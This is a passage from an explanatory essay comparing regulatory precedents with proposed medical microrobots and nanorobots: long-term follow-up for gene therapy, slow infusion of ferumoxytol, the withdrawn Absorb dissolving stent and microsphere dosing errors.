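An off-switch that needs a drug adds a second product to develop and test, and the hospital must have that drug ready. This is probably worth doing for an agent that can multiply or stay active for days. A capsule that dissolves during the procedure would leave hardly any time to use the switch.

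### Fifteen years of follow-up

A gene therapy can change a patient's cells permanently, and the FDA manages the remaining risk largely by monitoring patients after treatment. Its 2020 guidance recommends up to 15 years of follow-up for therapies that insert genes into chromosomes or edit them, and up to five years for those based on adeno-associated virus, which rarely inserts its genes into chromosomes. For the 15-year group, doctors examine patients regularly for at least five years. After that, a yearly phone call or questionnaire may be enough.

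The long follow-up period reflects what happened in two early gene therapy trials in Paris and London. Doctors treated 20 boys for a severe immune deficiency, and five developed leukaemia because the inserted gene had switched on a nearby cancer gene. One of them died. The leukaemias appeared two to six years after treatment, so a one-year trial would have found the benefits but missed the cancers.

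Skysona, a gene therapy for an inherited brain disease, is a more recent example. The FDA approved it in 2022, knowing that some trial patients had developed blood cancer. By August 2025, 10 of the 67 trial patients had done so, between 14 months and about 10 years after treatment. Nobody could remove the inserted genes, but doctors could test the treated boys' blood regularly and catch a cancer early. Follow-up helped future patients much more, because it led the FDA to restrict the therapy to patients without a suitable stem-cell donor.

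This safeguard could apply to any of the three agents without delaying anyone's treatment. How long follow-up should last depends on what stays in the body. Fifteen years might be reasonable for bladder beads that carry radioactive iodine, since cancers caused by radiation can take a decade or more to appear. For a DNA barrel that breaks down in days, a year or two would probably be enough to detect immune reactions and damage from misplaced drugs. For the ETH capsule, the length depends mainly on the tantalum.

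Follow-up is less useful when patients are old or very ill. Half of patients with glioblastoma, the brain cancer that BrainBots are meant to treat, die within about a year and a half, so few would live long enough to show a late effect. Researchers also lose touch with patients. If 5% of the remaining patients drop out each year, 46% are left after 15 years (0.95¹⁵), and those who became ill may be the hardest to find.

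### Injecting slowly and waiting

Ferumoxytol is probably the closest approved relative of a magnetic nanorobot. Its main danger is a sudden, severe allergic reaction. When the FDA approved it in 2009, a nurse could inject a full dose in about 17 seconds. Over the next five years, the agency received reports of 79 severe allergic reactions, 18 of them fatal despite immediate attempts at treatment. The FDA (2015) gave these figures when it changed the drug's instructions.

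Staff must now dilute the drug, give it over at least 15 minutes with emergency treatment at hand, and watch the patient for at least 30 minutes afterward. These rules remain in the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* from May 2026, under a boxed warning, the agency's strongest type of warning.

The slow infusion can be stopped partway, so if a patient reacts after three minutes, four fifths of the dose is still in the bag. The waiting period also fits the evidence, since 60 of the 79 reactions began during the injection or within five minutes of its end.

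Slow infusion seems to make reactions rarer as well. In trials of the rapid injection in people without kidney disease, 26 of 1,014 patients (2.6%) had a moderate or severe allergic reaction. In a later trial of the slow infusion, 4 of 997 did (0.4%). The trials were separate and enrolled somewhat different patients, so the true effect could be less than sixfold, but it would be surprising if there were none.

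A test dose would not have been a good substitute, because many of the patients who reacted had tolerated the drug before. Only about half of the 79 reactions happened at a patient's first dose.

A slow infusion would suit DNA barrels and take less than an hour, but it would reveal only fast reactions. If barrels were opening in healthy tissue and damaging it over several hours, the patient would have received the whole dose before anybody noticed. A doctor could spread the dose over several days, as with ferumoxytol, whose two doses are given three to eight days apart.

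The bladder beads do not enter the blood in large numbers, and a doctor who sees a reaction can drain them. Doctors can't give part of a magnetic capsule, but they could send capsules one at a time and check the patient between them. In a stroke, each pause would leave the artery blocked for longer, so doctors could not wait 15 minutes after every capsule.

### The stent that dissolved

A stent is a small tube that holds a narrowed artery open. Most stents are metal and stay in the body for life, which can leave the artery stiff and slightly inflamed. Abbott's Absorb was a plastic stent that released a drug, supported the artery while it healed and then dissolved over about three years. The FDA approved it in July 2016.

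The main US trial, ABSORB III, compared the Absorb stent with a metal stent in 2,008 patients. After one year, the treatment had failed in 7.8% of patients with Absorb and 6.1% of those with metal, a difference small enough to meet the trial's standard. After three years, however, clots had formed in 2.3% of the Absorb stents and 0.7% of the metal ones. The FDA warned doctors about the two-year results in March 2017, and Abbott stopped selling the stent that September, citing low sales.

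Plastic is weaker than metal, so Absorb's struts had to be about twice as thick, which disturbed blood flow. As the plastic broke down, loose pieces could also project into the artery. The extra risk seems to have disappeared between three and five years after implantation, when most of the plastic had gone, so for many patients the stent was most dangerous while it was dissolving as designed. Doctors could not remove a half-dissolved stent and could do little except keep patients on anti-clotting drugs for longer.

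Dissolving can still be a good idea. In April 2024 the FDA approved another dissolving stent from Abbott, for arteries below the knee. In its main trial, 74% of patients had a good result after one year, compared with 44% of those treated with only a balloon. The new stent did not have to compete with a very good metal stent, as Absorb did.

The ETH capsule would be half-dissolved for seconds rather than years, so this danger should be much smaller. But its nanoparticles could still clump in small vessels after the gelatin melted. The capsule's makers should therefore monitor patients until the particles are largely gone, not just until the capsule disappears from the X-ray image. That would take about three months for particles with a 21-day half-life, and could take several years for particles with a polystyrene layer. A DNA device would need only days or weeks of monitoring, while monitoring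 for the bladder beads should continue for as long as gold and silica remain in the tumour.

Waiting for such results before approval would delay treatment for everyone else. A three-year trial of Absorb would have kept it off the market until about 2018, and patients would have lost little, because the metal stent was at least as good. The same delay would be much harder to defend for a drug carrier that clearly prolonged the lives of people with glioblastoma. In that case, regulators would do better to approve the carrier on early results and require the maker to continue the study.

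### Are these better models than the pacemaker?

There is a strong case that regulators should look to these treatments before pacemakers. A pacemaker's safety depends heavily on what doctors can do after the operation, and they can do none of it with a DNA barrel. Radioactive beads and iron nanoparticles also resemble the agents physically. The beads, called microspheres, are a few dozen micrometres wide, and a doctor releases them from a catheter into an artery. Many microrobots would enter the body in nearly the same way.

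These treatments also show that regulators do not require treatments to be reversible. They have accepted permanent risks when the disease was serious enough, and tightened the rules when patients were harmed. A company developing a DNA device could use almost the same methods: a labelled test dose, a slow infusion, measurements of what remains in each organ and several years of follow-up.

But none of these treatments involves equipment that keeps controlling the product after release. If the power fails while a doctor is injecting microspheres, the doctor can stop, and the beads already in the liver are no more dangerous than before. A magnetic capsule in an artery would drift uncontrolled in the blood. Ferumoxytol also has no software that could misidentify a shadow as a capsule, and nobody has to check that a gene therapy is compatible with a particular version of a set of coils.

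These precedents partly cover operator error. Doctors have put microspheres in the wrong part of the liver or given the wrong amount, and US hospitals generally have to report a treatment to the nuclear regulator if the dose differs from the prescribed one by 20% or more. That system would suit magnetic capsules quite well if hospitals had to report any capsule that entered the wrong branch. But most mistakes with microspheres happen before the beads leave the catheter, while an operator steering a capsule can also make mistakes afterwards.

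The reply applies more to some agents than to others. It hardly applies to DNA barrels and urea-powered beads, which need no steering equipment. For BrainBots, it applies to the light source. It applies most strongly to the ETH capsule, because its makers could prove that every ingredient clears safely from the liver and still not know how often the magnets would send the capsule into the wrong artery.
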